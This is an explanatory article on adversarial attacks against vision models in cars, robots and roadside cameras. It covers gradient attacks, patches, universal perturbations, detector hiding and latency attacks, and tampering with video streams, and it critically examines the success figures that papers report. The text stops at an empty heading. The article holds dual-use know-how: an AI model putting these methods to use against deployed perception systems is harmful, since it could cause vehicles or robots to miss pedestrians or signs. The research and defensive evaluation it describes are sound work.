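# Adversarial attacks on AI vision systems during operation, and what they mean for safety-critical perception

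## How a camera-based system sees, and where an attacker can interfere

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate change to a scene, the light reaching a camera, or the image data that causes a computer to misinterpret what is in front of the camera. The target is almost always a deep neural network, a model with parameters, often many millions of them, that developers adjust using example images until its outputs are correct. Cars, roadside cameras, surveillance systems and industrial robots all use such models. Some of these uses are safety functions, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near, whose failure can directly raise the risk of injury.

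Christian Szegedy's group discovered in 2014 that a tiny alteration to an image could change a network's answer, according to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022). Alexey Kurakin and colleagues produced the effect in the physical world in 2016, according to *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022).

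Researchers call the change a perturbation. If a model with parameters θ turns an image x into the answer y = f(θ, x), the attacker wants a perturbation δ for which f(θ, x + δ) differs from y. Attackers usually find δ with gradient methods, which calculate how the answer shifts as each pixel changes. The formula assumes that the attacker can add δ directly to the image, which someone standing on the pavement cannot do. What an attacker can change depends on which stages between the scene and the decision they can reach.

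### One frame, from scene to action

Consider one frame from a car's camera as the car approaches a stop sign. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline*, divide its path into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research.)

The frame begins as light reflected by the sign. At this stage, an attacker can stick a pattern on the sign, put up a screen, project an image, or shine a lamp or laser at the scene. The attacker needs a place within view but no access to the car's electronics. The physical attacks that Kühr and colleagues rated worked at distances from under a metre to somewhere below 100 metres.

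The light then passes through the lens. An attacker who can touch the camera can cover the lens with a patterned transparent film. An attacker without physical access may instead aim light at the camera so that reflections inside the lens leave artefacts in the picture. Sound can disturb lenses with moving focus parts, but only from less than ten centimetres away, according to the same ratings.

The sensor sits behind the lens. It is a grid of elements that measure brightness but cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of colour filters. Many sensors read the grid line by line, which is called a rolling shutter. Light that flickers fast enough reaches some lines and misses others, leaving stripes in the image. Some sensors also respond to infrared light that people cannot see, and electromagnetic interference can distort the readings of others. An attacker must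 be nearby and often needs purpose-built equipment, but does not have to log in to the system.

An image signal processor turns the mosaic into a full-colour picture, removes noise, reduces the number of brightness levels, and often shrinks and compresses the result. These steps can erase a faint pattern, which is part of why attacks designed on stored images work badly in the street. Wei, Pu and colleagues explain that the perturbations in such attacks tend to cover the whole image and to be too inconspicuous for a camera to capture clearly. Attackers can also exploit the shrinking step, and researchers have built images that look harmless at full size but become a different image when software scales them down. Many systems set the exposure from the previous image, so a bright light in one frame can alter the next.

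Images travel from the sensor to the computer as a data stream, over a cable in a car and perhaps over a network from a roadside camera. Whoever controls that link can replace whole frames. Tapping the cable is hard. Kühr and colleagues give one such attack a low risk rating because it needs several pieces of custom equipment, a team of experts and near-contact with the hardware. An attacker who has compromised the receiving computer can also replace frames. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) assumes, but does not demonstrate, that the attacker has already taken control of a roadside computer or its video stream.

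When the frame reaches the model, malicious code on the same machine could alter the frame's pixel values directly, literally adding δ to x. Kühr and colleagues find that attacks on later layers of the path generally do more damage but are often less feasible, particularly where the attacker has to break into something else first.

A tracker links the model's detections from successive frames into a single object with a position and a speed, a planner decides whether to brake, and a controller applies the brakes. Many vehicles also combine the camera's output with radar, map data or lidar (ranging by laser), and some commercial systems store past detections. Attackers usually affect these stages indirectly, through errors introduced earlier in the system. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which a detection box that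 is consistently off-target for a few frames causes the tracker to follow a false path.

Much of the literature distinguishes only "digital" attacks, which alter pixels after the camera has captured them, from "physical" attacks, which alter something before that. *GhostImage* (2020), a study of light aimed at cameras, also separates attacks on the sensing mechanism from attacks on the object in view. Tampering with the training data, which the US standards institute NIST classes as poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), happens before the system is in use and is a different subject.

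### What the model reports, and what an attacker may want

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, such as a close-cropped picture of a road sign. An object detector finds the objects in an image and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score. The system discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold, and many detectors then merge overlapping boxes in a step called non-maximum suppression.

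An attacker can try to make a classifier give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a chosen wrong label (a targeted attack), which is harder. Against a detector, the attacker has more options. One of the attacks in *TOG* (2020) makes a detector label a stop sign as an umbrella, but other attacks change which objects it detects. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, which only requires pushing the object's score below the threshold. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. Success against a classifier is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a detector. For example, a sticker that changes a classifier's label for a cropped picture of a sign may not stop a detector from drawing a box around the sign.

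A less obvious goal is to slow the system down. *Overload* (2023) defines a latency attack as a search for the perturbation, within a set size limit, that maximises the system's expected processing time for an input. Attackers usually do this by flooding the later processing steps with phantom objects. In *SlowPerception* (2024), processing these objects took about 0.02 seconds in non-maximum suppression and 8.22 seconds in tracking; a car at 50 km/h covers more than 100 metres in that time. *TrackFlood* (2026) extends the idea to newer detectors that have no suppression step. In one example, changing each colour channel by at most eight brightness levels out of 256 raised the number of detections from 7 to 40, and the tracker had to do the extra work. The attacker in that example could change the pixels directly and knew the model's parameters.

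### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker has to work without them, using the model's outputs or a substitute model. (Many authors add "grey-box" for partial knowledge.) An attacker using a substitute trains it, builds a perturbation against it, and hopes for transfer, meaning that the perturbation also works on the real model. Zhang and colleagues note that black-box variants are usually weaker. Querying the real model takes time and risks discovery. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) reports 50 to 100 queries for two methods and more than 600 for another.

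An attacker can have knowledge of a system without access to it, or the reverse. Using a printed sticker requires no access to any computer, but designing it may have required the model's full parameters. The attacker in Hasan and colleagues' study needs the video stream but no knowledge of the victim's detector, because the attack pastes earlier background over each pedestrian and leaves no pedestrian to detect.

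### What "real time" means

A system processing live video has to keep within its frame budget, the time between two frames, which is about 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. Lower frame rates allow more time. The 2024 survey of detector attacks puts the minimum for traffic monitoring at 10 frames per second, a budget of 100 milliseconds, and the minimum for watching people walk through an area at two or three. The same survey lists attack methods that need at most 0.05 seconds per image and others that need from one minute to more than ten. A method that takes 0.05 seconds can keep up with video at 10 frames per second but not at 30. Delay attacks try to slow the detector so that it exceeds its frame budget. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a defence that restored a detector on a small onboard computer from 13 frames per second to 43, cutting the time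 per frame from about 77 milliseconds to 23.

Authors use "real time" for very different attacks. In a precomputed attack, the attacker calculates the perturbation beforehand and only applies it while the camera is running. *TOG* includes a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that misleads the model on most images. Applying it takes almost no computation because it only has to be added to each frame. A printed sticker is also precomputed. The main difficulty is that the pattern has to work on frames the attacker has never seen.

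A per-frame attack calculates or updates the perturbation for each incoming frame. If this takes longer than the time available per frame, the attacker must delay the video, skip frames or apply an outdated perturbation. Hasan and colleagues measured average times of 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on a data-centre graphics processor, roughly two to five times the interval between frames at 30 frames per second. They call 0.1 to 0.2 seconds "near real time", based on a vehicle-communication standard's 100-millisecond limit for safety-critical applications. They took their test frames from recorded video, at one frame every two seconds, so they measured computing speed and did not demonstrate the attack on a live feed.

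A subtler problem for any attack that must observe its input before acting is that the data it observed have already passed by the time it acts. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) addressed this for voice commands with a generator that used the sound so far to choose perturbations for the sound still to come. The attack worked, but less well than a version that had access to the whole command first.

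In the remaining sense, the attacker uses a physical device that reacts to the scene, typically a computer-controlled projector or laser, because light is easier to adapt than print. Li and colleagues describe a system that predicts the position and angle of a traffic sign and steers a laser pattern onto it as the view changes. They class it as a physical attack but list CARLA, a driving simulator, as its test environment. Such a device must sense the scene, calculate a pattern and emit it before the geometry changes too much, but it need not match the camera frame by frame.

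### Frames, encounters and drives

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack reached its goal. This rate depends on what counts as a trial. Hasan and colleagues count each frame as a trial, and the attack succeeds if the detector no longer finds any pedestrians in it. They excluded frames in which the detector had found no pedestrians before the attack, and frames for which the attack had no clean background to paste. Their best rate, 94.48%, therefore covers only frames where the attack could run.

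An attack's success rate per frame can't be converted into a success rate per encounter, meaning one approach to one object, without further assumptions. If an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames and each frame is independent, the chance of hiding it for 30 frames in a row, or one second of video, is 0.9³⁰, about 4%. Real consecutive frames are similar, so missed detections cluster and long gaps are more likely than this calculation suggests. However, trackers retain an object through short gaps in detection. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) cites a case in which even 98% success against the detector could leave the tracking result unaffected.

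Repeated encounters over a whole drive can favor the attacker. An attack that works in only 5% of encounters has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20, if the encounters are independent and the attacker can reach all of them.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how the same attacks affected both the detector and the car's driving. They filmed altered stop signs on a real road, recorded how often detectors missed them at each distance, and fed those rates into a driving simulator. The most effective attack made the detector miss the sign in 71.2% of frames. In ten simulated drives at each of three speeds, the car never ran the sign, because the tracker always picked it up while the car still had room to stop.

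The 71.2% figure is the unweighted average of the miss rates over nine distance bands from 4 to 45 metres. The detector, an older model named YOLO v2, did not detect the sign beyond 20 metres even when it was clean. The same average for the clean sign is 66.4%, so by this measure the attack added about five percentage points.

Zero violations in thirty runs is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 10%. The simulation also dropped detections at random within each distance band, so the long unbroken gaps that would defeat a tracker may have been rarer than they are on a road.

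### What each kind of study can establish

Calculations on stored images show that a misleading perturbation exists and how small it can be, but not whether an attacker could deliver it to a model. Experiments on video streams assume the attacker already has access to the data path, and test whether the attack can keep up with the video and stay effective from frame to frame. Physical experiments place a pattern or a light in front of a real camera, so they can show whether the effect survives changes in distance, angle and weather, but most only count the frames in which the attack works.

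Closed-loop trials are the only tests in which the model's output moves a real or simulated vehicle or robot and so changes the next frame. Researchers can use them to count wrong actions, within the limits of the tracker, planner and simulator. Such trials were rare in the 2022 survey of driving security, where 25.4% of all studies and 7.4% of those on camera object detection tested the whole system. Product tests show what one commercial system did in one software version, and an update can change the result. The researchers usually see only the system's inputs and behaviour, so when an attack fails they may be unable to tell which stage stopped it.

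## How misleading perturbations are calculated

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model's answer for an image x moves away from the correct answer y. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image so that the loss grows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem like this:

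maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every perturbation δ in the allowed set S

For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the chosen wrong label.

The allowed set is usually defined by a limit on the perturbation's size, which researchers measure in several ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the L0 distance is the number of changed pixels. An L∞ limit of 8/255 allows every colour value of every pixel to change by up to eight brightness levels out of 255, a change many researchers treat as invisible. These limits describe what a person might notice, but they are a poor guide to what someone can do with a sticker or a lamp. A sticker, for example, changes few pixels but changes them a lot.

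### One step, and why it is enough

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image states, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. One backward pass through the network calculates it, much as in training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method:

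δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack adds ε to each pixel value whose increase would raise the loss and subtracts ε from each one whose increase would lower it. If the loss were exactly linear in the image, no other perturbation that changes each value by at most ε would raise the loss more.

A linear example shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose a model computes one score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let the attacker change every value by 2/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the products are positive and the score moves by

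150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

If the signs are random, most of the products cancel. The typical movement (one standard deviation) is then

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03

The aligned change is 388 times as effective as the random one, although both alter each pixel by the same amount. For comparison, if the signs of the weights are random, the score of a uniformly mid-grey image has a standard deviation of about 1.9. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an aligned change moves the score by the limit times the average weight size times the number of inputs, so the effect grows with the number of inputs while the change to each pixel stays the same.

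This explains why a model can work despite camera noise and still fail on a fainter, calculated pattern. Measurements on real networks show the same difference, though it is much smaller. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), random perturbations changed a network's answer for 8–10% of images, while calculated ones changed it for 34–51%.

The example assumes that the attacker can set all 150,528 values independently and exactly, which no printed or projected pattern achieves. It also treats the model as linear, although deep networks are nonlinear. It does not explain why training would produce weights that make no sense to a person.

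The early success rates were high, but they describe small or old networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Those perturbations changed each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is clearly visible, though people could still read the digits. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method produced error rates of 63–69% for limits anywhere between 2 and 32. Making the limit sixteen times larger therefore barely changed the error rate. This suggests that one long straight step overshoots, because the gradient at the starting image is a poor guide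 far away from it.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent takes short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value beyond the limit back to the limit. The attack often begins at a random point within the limit rather than at the original image.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much extra steps strengthen an attack. They used a network that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and had been trained on attacked images to make it more robust. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven small steps and 45.8% after twenty. All the attacks could change pixel values by at most eight brightness levels. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the number of attack steps is also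 given.

An attack that only moves in directions that increase the model's loss can get stuck at a local maximum, below the highest loss possible. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. From these experiments, they conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

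The method also works on newer kinds of model with little change. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies it to PaliGemma 2, a model that takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text. The image showed a red traffic light, and the prompt asked whether to stop or go. The attack's loss was the score for "stop" minus the score for "go". After four steps, "stop" still scored higher than "go" (13.1 to 11.8), but after eight, "go" scored higher (13.3 to 9.1). The same procedure could make the model answer "eject", a reply that the designer of a stop-or-go system might never have planned for. The attacker had access to the full model and knew the exact prompt.

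### The smallest change that works

In a minimal-change attack, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a given outcome, rather than the most damaging one within a fixed limit, as in the attacks so far. The size of the smallest perturbation also measures how close the image is to a wrong answer.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, offered an efficient way to estimate that distance. A classifier gives each class k a score f_k(x) and reports the class with the highest score, here called c. DeepFool treats the scores as linear for a moment and estimates how far away the boundary with each other class is. The formula, as *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives it, is

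|f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₂

which is the gap between the two scores divided by the fastest rate at which a change to the image can close it. The algorithm moves the image straight to the nearest estimated boundary, recalculates everything there because the real boundary curves, and stops once the label changes. The attacker does not get to choose the wrong class. For a linear classifier the first step is exact. For a deep network the result is an estimate, and a smaller perturbation may exist.

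In the linear example, closing a score gap of 1 requires changing each value by about 0.00066, or a sixth of one brightness level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so rounding would erase the perturbation. The attacker would instead have to change a sixth of the values by one full level each.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks that do aim for a chosen label t. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) writes their problem as minimising the distance D(x, x + δ), subject to the model answering t and every pixel value remaining valid. The trouble is that a label either is t or is not, which gives an algorithm no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a penalty, minimising

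D(x, x + δ) + c · g(x + δ)

where g measures how far the score of t falls short of its strongest rival, and the constant c sets how much that shortfall counts against the size of the change. They made separate versions for the L0, L2 and L∞ distances and used them to break defensive distillation, a defence of the time that retrained a network once to harden it. The attacker can also demand that t win by a wide margin. This costs a larger perturbation, but Carlini and Wagner recommended such high-confidence examples for testing whether an attack on an unprotected model carries over to a protected one.

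### One perturbation for many images

Unlike the attacks above, a universal perturbation can be calculated without first having the image it will alter, so it suits a camera that is already running. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) states two conditions for such a perturbation. Its size must stay within the limit, and the probability that it changes the model's answer for a randomly drawn image must reach a level the attacker sets.

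Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated universal perturbations by going through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed on an image, the algorithm used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that worked, added it, and shrank the total back to the size limit. It repeated this over the whole set until the perturbation worked on enough of the images. The perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) remained effective when tested on 50,000 ImageNet images not used to calculate them. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) gives a success rate of about 80% for perturbations with about 4% of the image's magnitude, and about 50% when the attacker had only 2,000 training images.

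Each of these percentages is a fooling ratio, the share of images whose label changes. A change from one dog breed to another counts the same as a change from a dog to a lorry, so the ratio overstates the danger for a system that only needs to detect a dog.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, needed only 64 images to exceed 60% on the same kind of test. Their perturbation was the leading singular vector of a hidden layer's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each of the layer's outputs responds to each input value. This vector is the direction in which a small change to the input changes the layer's outputs most.

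Work on vision-language models is more recent and less settled. *LAMP* (2026) reports success rates with the model Mantis-CLIP of 72.6% on a captioning benchmark and 73.4% on a question-answering benchmark, compared with 23.2% and 29.5% for an earlier method. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found no previous study of universal perturbations against driving systems built on vision-language models.

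### RisingAttacK

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) also uses singular vectors, but for a harder goal. Its attack, RisingAttacK, aims to control all of a model's top predictions and their order. For example, the goal might be to make the model rank "car" first, "tree" second and "table" third for a picture of a dog.

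At each step, the algorithm replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current image, which turns the requirement that each target outrank the next into a set of linear inequalities. The singular vectors of the corresponding Jacobian give the few directions in the image that affect this ranking. For ten targets, there are about 60 such directions, compared with 150,528 pixel values, and finding the smallest combination of them that satisfies the inequalities is a small, standard optimisation problem. The algorithm applies the result, recalculates the approximation and repeats for 30 or 60 steps. It also trims the most extreme 0.5% of the pixel changes.

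Paniagua and colleagues tested the attack on four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They used 1,000 images that all four models classified correctly, with five random target lists for each list length. They compared the attack with an earlier one, QuadAttacK. The table gives results for 60 steps. A trial is one image with one target list. The largest pixel change is averaged over the successful trials and converted here to brightness levels out of 255.

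| Model and number of targets | Success, RisingAttacK | Success, QuadAttacK | Largest pixel change, RisingAttacK | Largest pixel change, QuadAttacK | Seconds per image, RisingAttacK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50, 20 | 83.1% | 83.4% | 7.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-50, 30 | 66.4% | 20.8% | 13.0 | 34.4 | 17.0 |
| ViT-B, 5 | 57.1% | 99.8% | 3.3 | 7.3 | 4.4 |

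The paper's claim that RisingAttacK "consistently surpasses" QuadAttacK rests on a combined measure that multiplies the ratio of the success rates by the average ratio of the perturbation sizes. This measure can favor an attack that fails far more often. In the last row of the table, RisingAttacK failed on more than two-fifths of the trials and QuadAttacK almost never failed, yet RisingAttacK still scored 1.76, where anything above 1 counts as better. Perturbation sizes come only from successful trials, so an attack that fails on the hard images can appear to need smaller perturbations. Paniagua and colleagues warn that the sizes are comparable only where success rates are similar. By that standard, the ResNet-50 result for 20 targets is solid, because the two attacks succeeded equally often and RisingAttacK's largest change was about a quarter the size of QuadAttacK's.

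The attack has limited practical meaning for safety-critical cameras. It requires the model's parameters and control of every pixel, and even the fastest case in the table takes about 18 times as long as one frame lasts at 30 frames per second. For one target on ResNet-50, the average change per pixel value is about 0.3 of a brightness level, and the method as formulated keeps values in the valid range without rounding them to whole levels. Much of such a perturbation might not survive being saved as an ordinary image, let alone being filmed. The researchers' university, NC State, announced that the team had released the code so that others could test their networks, and that its next goal was to develop defences.

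### Why trained models are vulnerable

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, but this lets many small input changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large effect. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at boundaries, so if the explanation were literally true, an image and its perturbed version should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

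That result refutes the strict version of the account, but perhaps not the useful one. A curve made of many short straight pieces with nearly equal slopes still behaves much like a line, and the number of creases doesn't measure how sharply the slope changes at each. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) starts from a 2021 proof that networks with random parameters are almost linear at the scale of these perturbations. Its attack picks target classes as one would for a linear classifier, and it ran five times faster than the best existing attack and succeeded more often. This is decent evidence that trained networks are also close to linear over short distances, though they are not over longer ones. As the limit on perturbation size grew, Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient.

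Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models learn such weights because the data contain patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. The score in the linear example would be a non-robust feature if it averaged, say, +3 for the correct class, because an aligned perturbation would lower that average by 11.8, to −8.8.

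"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which researchers altered each training image with a small perturbation that made a standard network assign it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images. It classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations must have carried information that also holds for unaltered images.

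The researcher Gabriel Goh showed that visible features had leaked slightly into the new labels, which could partly explain the result. A second version of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues addresses this objection. Every image in a given original class received the same wrong label, so a network relying on visible features would learn to misclassify the test images. The network still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

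Other objections narrow the claim. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are less alien than they seem, because they respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

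The linear and non-robust-feature accounts mostly explain different things and can both be right. Near-linearity explains how small changes to an image add up to a large change in a model's output, and non-robust features explain why training makes the model sensitive to patterns people cannot see. The feature account better explains transfer, where adversarial examples made for one model also fool another. Models trained on similar data should learn similar hidden patterns, whereas a flaw in one model's weights should not affect other models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, and the designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which contained no useful features, did not transfer.

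### Whole image, patch and overlay

To describe an attacker who cannot reach every pixel, researchers use a mask m, a grid with the value 1 where the attacker can change the image and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying pixel by pixel gives three cases:

- whole image: x + δ
- patch: (1 − m)x + mδ
- overlay: x + mδ

When δ covers the whole image, it has to be small to stay hidden. A patch, such as a sticker, replaces what was there, so δ can take any valid pixel value and only the area is limited. An overlay, such as projected light or a translucent film on the lens, adds to what was there, and the original surface still shows through. Projected light can only brighten, so δ cannot have negative values.

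In the linear example, a patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of the image and contains 7,500 values. On a mid-grey background, the attacker can shift each value by 0.5 in whichever direction helps the attack. This moves the score by 37.5, three times as much as the faint whole-image change. A light can only brighten the region, so it helps the attack on only half of the values. If it adds at most 0.1 to each, it moves the score by up to about 3.8.

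The gradient methods stay the same, except that the algorithm updates only the pixels inside the mask. NVIDIA did this with a white square in the traffic-light picture and found the result brittle, because a physical sticker would have needed pixel-perfect placement. Attackers who want to print a pattern therefore optimise it over many simulated positions, angles and lighting conditions at once.

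### Attacks without the parameters

A black-box attacker cannot access the target model's gradients, so a transfer attack requires a substitute model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes how an attacker can train the substitute on the target's outputs for selected images, then apply any white-box method to it.

How well perturbations calculated on one model work against another depends on how alike the two models are. Mądry and colleagues tested seven-step perturbations against a CIFAR-10 network hardened against such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 50.0% when the perturbations were calculated on the network itself, and to 64.2% when they were calculated on an independently trained and equally hardened copy. Perturbations from a copy with ordinary training lowered its accuracy only to 86.0%. An attacker who knows the design of a car's vision model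 but not how its maker trained it could likewise produce perturbations that have little effect.

If attackers can see the target's scores, they can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the score changes. Moving every value up and down in turn takes 301,056 queries for a single gradient of a 224 × 224 image. Changing many values together takes fewer queries but makes the attack weaker. Suppose that in the linear example the attacker divides the values into blocks at random and uses one query per block to learn whether to shift it up or down. The score moves by about 0.24 with 100 blocks and 0.77 with 1,000, so ten times as many queries have roughly three times the effect. An attacker who knows the weights can move it by 11.8. Real attacks do better than random blocks because neighbouring pixels tend to affect the score in similar ways, which helps explain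 why some detector attacks need no more than 100 queries.

Some systems return only a label, with no score. An attacker can then find the decision boundary by starting from an image the model already misclassifies and moving it towards the original until the label flips back. The attacker tests small random changes at that point and uses which ones flip the label to work out which way the boundary runs. Each test gives at most one bit of information, whereas a score shows how much the output changed, so label-only attacks generally need many more queries.

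Attacks that need thousands of queries are rarely practical in a moving scene. At one query per frame and 30 frames per second, 1,000 queries take 33 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers more than 450 metres. The method also relies on comparing the model's outputs for nearly identical images, and when the camera moves, a score may change because of the new view rather than the attacker's perturbation. The realistic approach is to run the queries beforehand, on a recorded frame and a purchased copy of the product, and bring the finished pattern to the scene as a precomputed attack.

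### Changing the loss for object detectors

A classifier's loss concerns one label. A detector proposes many candidate boxes, each with a position, an objectness score for whether it contains anything, and a probability for every class. Its training loss adds up the errors in all of these. *TOG* keeps the update rule of projected gradient descent and changes only the objective expressed by the loss.

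For a hiding attack, the attacker uses an empty scene as the reference output and minimises the loss, which lowers the objectness of every candidate box. This is demanding because several candidates usually cover the same object, and one left above the threshold is enough for a detection. For an appearing attack, the attacker uses the detector's own correct output as the reference and maximises the loss, which fills the image with false boxes. To swap labels, the attacker keeps the boxes from that output, changes their classes to wrong ones in the reference and minimises the loss.

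With ten steps and a limit of about eight brightness levels, the hiding attack cut a YOLOv3 detector's mean average precision from 83.43 to 0.31. This standard score, out of 100, falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. A universal version of the attack was weaker, and its effect varied much more between detectors. It cut the same YOLOv3 detector's score to 14.16, but reduced SSD512's only from 79.83 to 46.17. These results are from 2020, on detectors that newer designs have since replaced, and the attacker had direct access to the pixels.

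The weaker version matters for live video because it can be applied quickly enough to keep up with the frames. On a smaller YOLOv3 model, the hiding attack took 0.37 seconds per image. It used at most ten steps, so each step took at least 37 milliseconds on average. On that graphics card, even one step would have exceeded the roughly 33 milliseconds available per frame at 30 frames per second. The universal perturbation took eight hours to calculate in advance and 1.36 milliseconds to apply.

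## Experiments that alter the live video stream

An attacker who controls the link between a camera and a model can add a number to every pixel, as the attack formulas assume. Distance, glare and viewing angle no longer matter much, but time does, because a new frame arrives about every 33 milliseconds and the attacker can't see it in advance.

Most of the experiments assume that the attacker already has access to the video stream. *Adversarial Detection* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2022) points to one possible way to get it. Security researchers had earlier isolated one program within the Robot Operating System, a common framework for connecting a robot's software, and altered the sensor data it received while the program kept running normally.

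### False objects, one frame at a time

The attack in *Adversarial Detection* makes a detector report objects that are not there, in a place the attacker chooses. The attacker uses a web page to mark an area of the picture, and the software adds a faint overlay to that area. The targets were YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, detectors that process the whole image in a single pass.

These detectors divide the image into three grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells and propose three boxes for each cell, which makes 10,647 candidates per frame. For candidate i, let cᵢ be the raw objectness score and pᵢₖ the raw score for class k. The detector reports a box only if the two are high together. To create one false stop sign, the attack therefore looks for the overlay that maximises

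maxᵢ σ(cᵢ) · σ(pᵢ,stop)

where σ squeezes a score into the range from 0 to 1. Only the best candidate counts, so the attack usually produces one box. Replacing the maximum with a sum over all candidates produces many. The calculation itself is projected gradient descent with a mask.

Wu and colleagues report a success rate of about 90% within about 20 steps in their abstract, but 90% after 30 steps in their detailed results. Each trial used one still photograph and counted as a success if at least one false object of any class appeared, which is easier to achieve than producing a false stop sign.

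On a desktop graphics card, one step of the attack took 41 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera. Twenty steps took 780 milliseconds, or about 23 frames. The first false box appeared after about 0.3 seconds on average when the overlay covered 2.4% of the image, and after 0.18 seconds when it covered 9.5%.

Wu and colleagues get round this by keeping the overlay from the previous frame and improving it a little on the next one. Consecutive frames look alike, so most of the earlier work still applies. They ran the system with a laptop camera, a simulated robot and a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, which showed that the software works on live images. However, the success rates all come from still photographs, so they don't measure how long a false stop sign would last while the robot turned a corner.

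### How hard the time limit is

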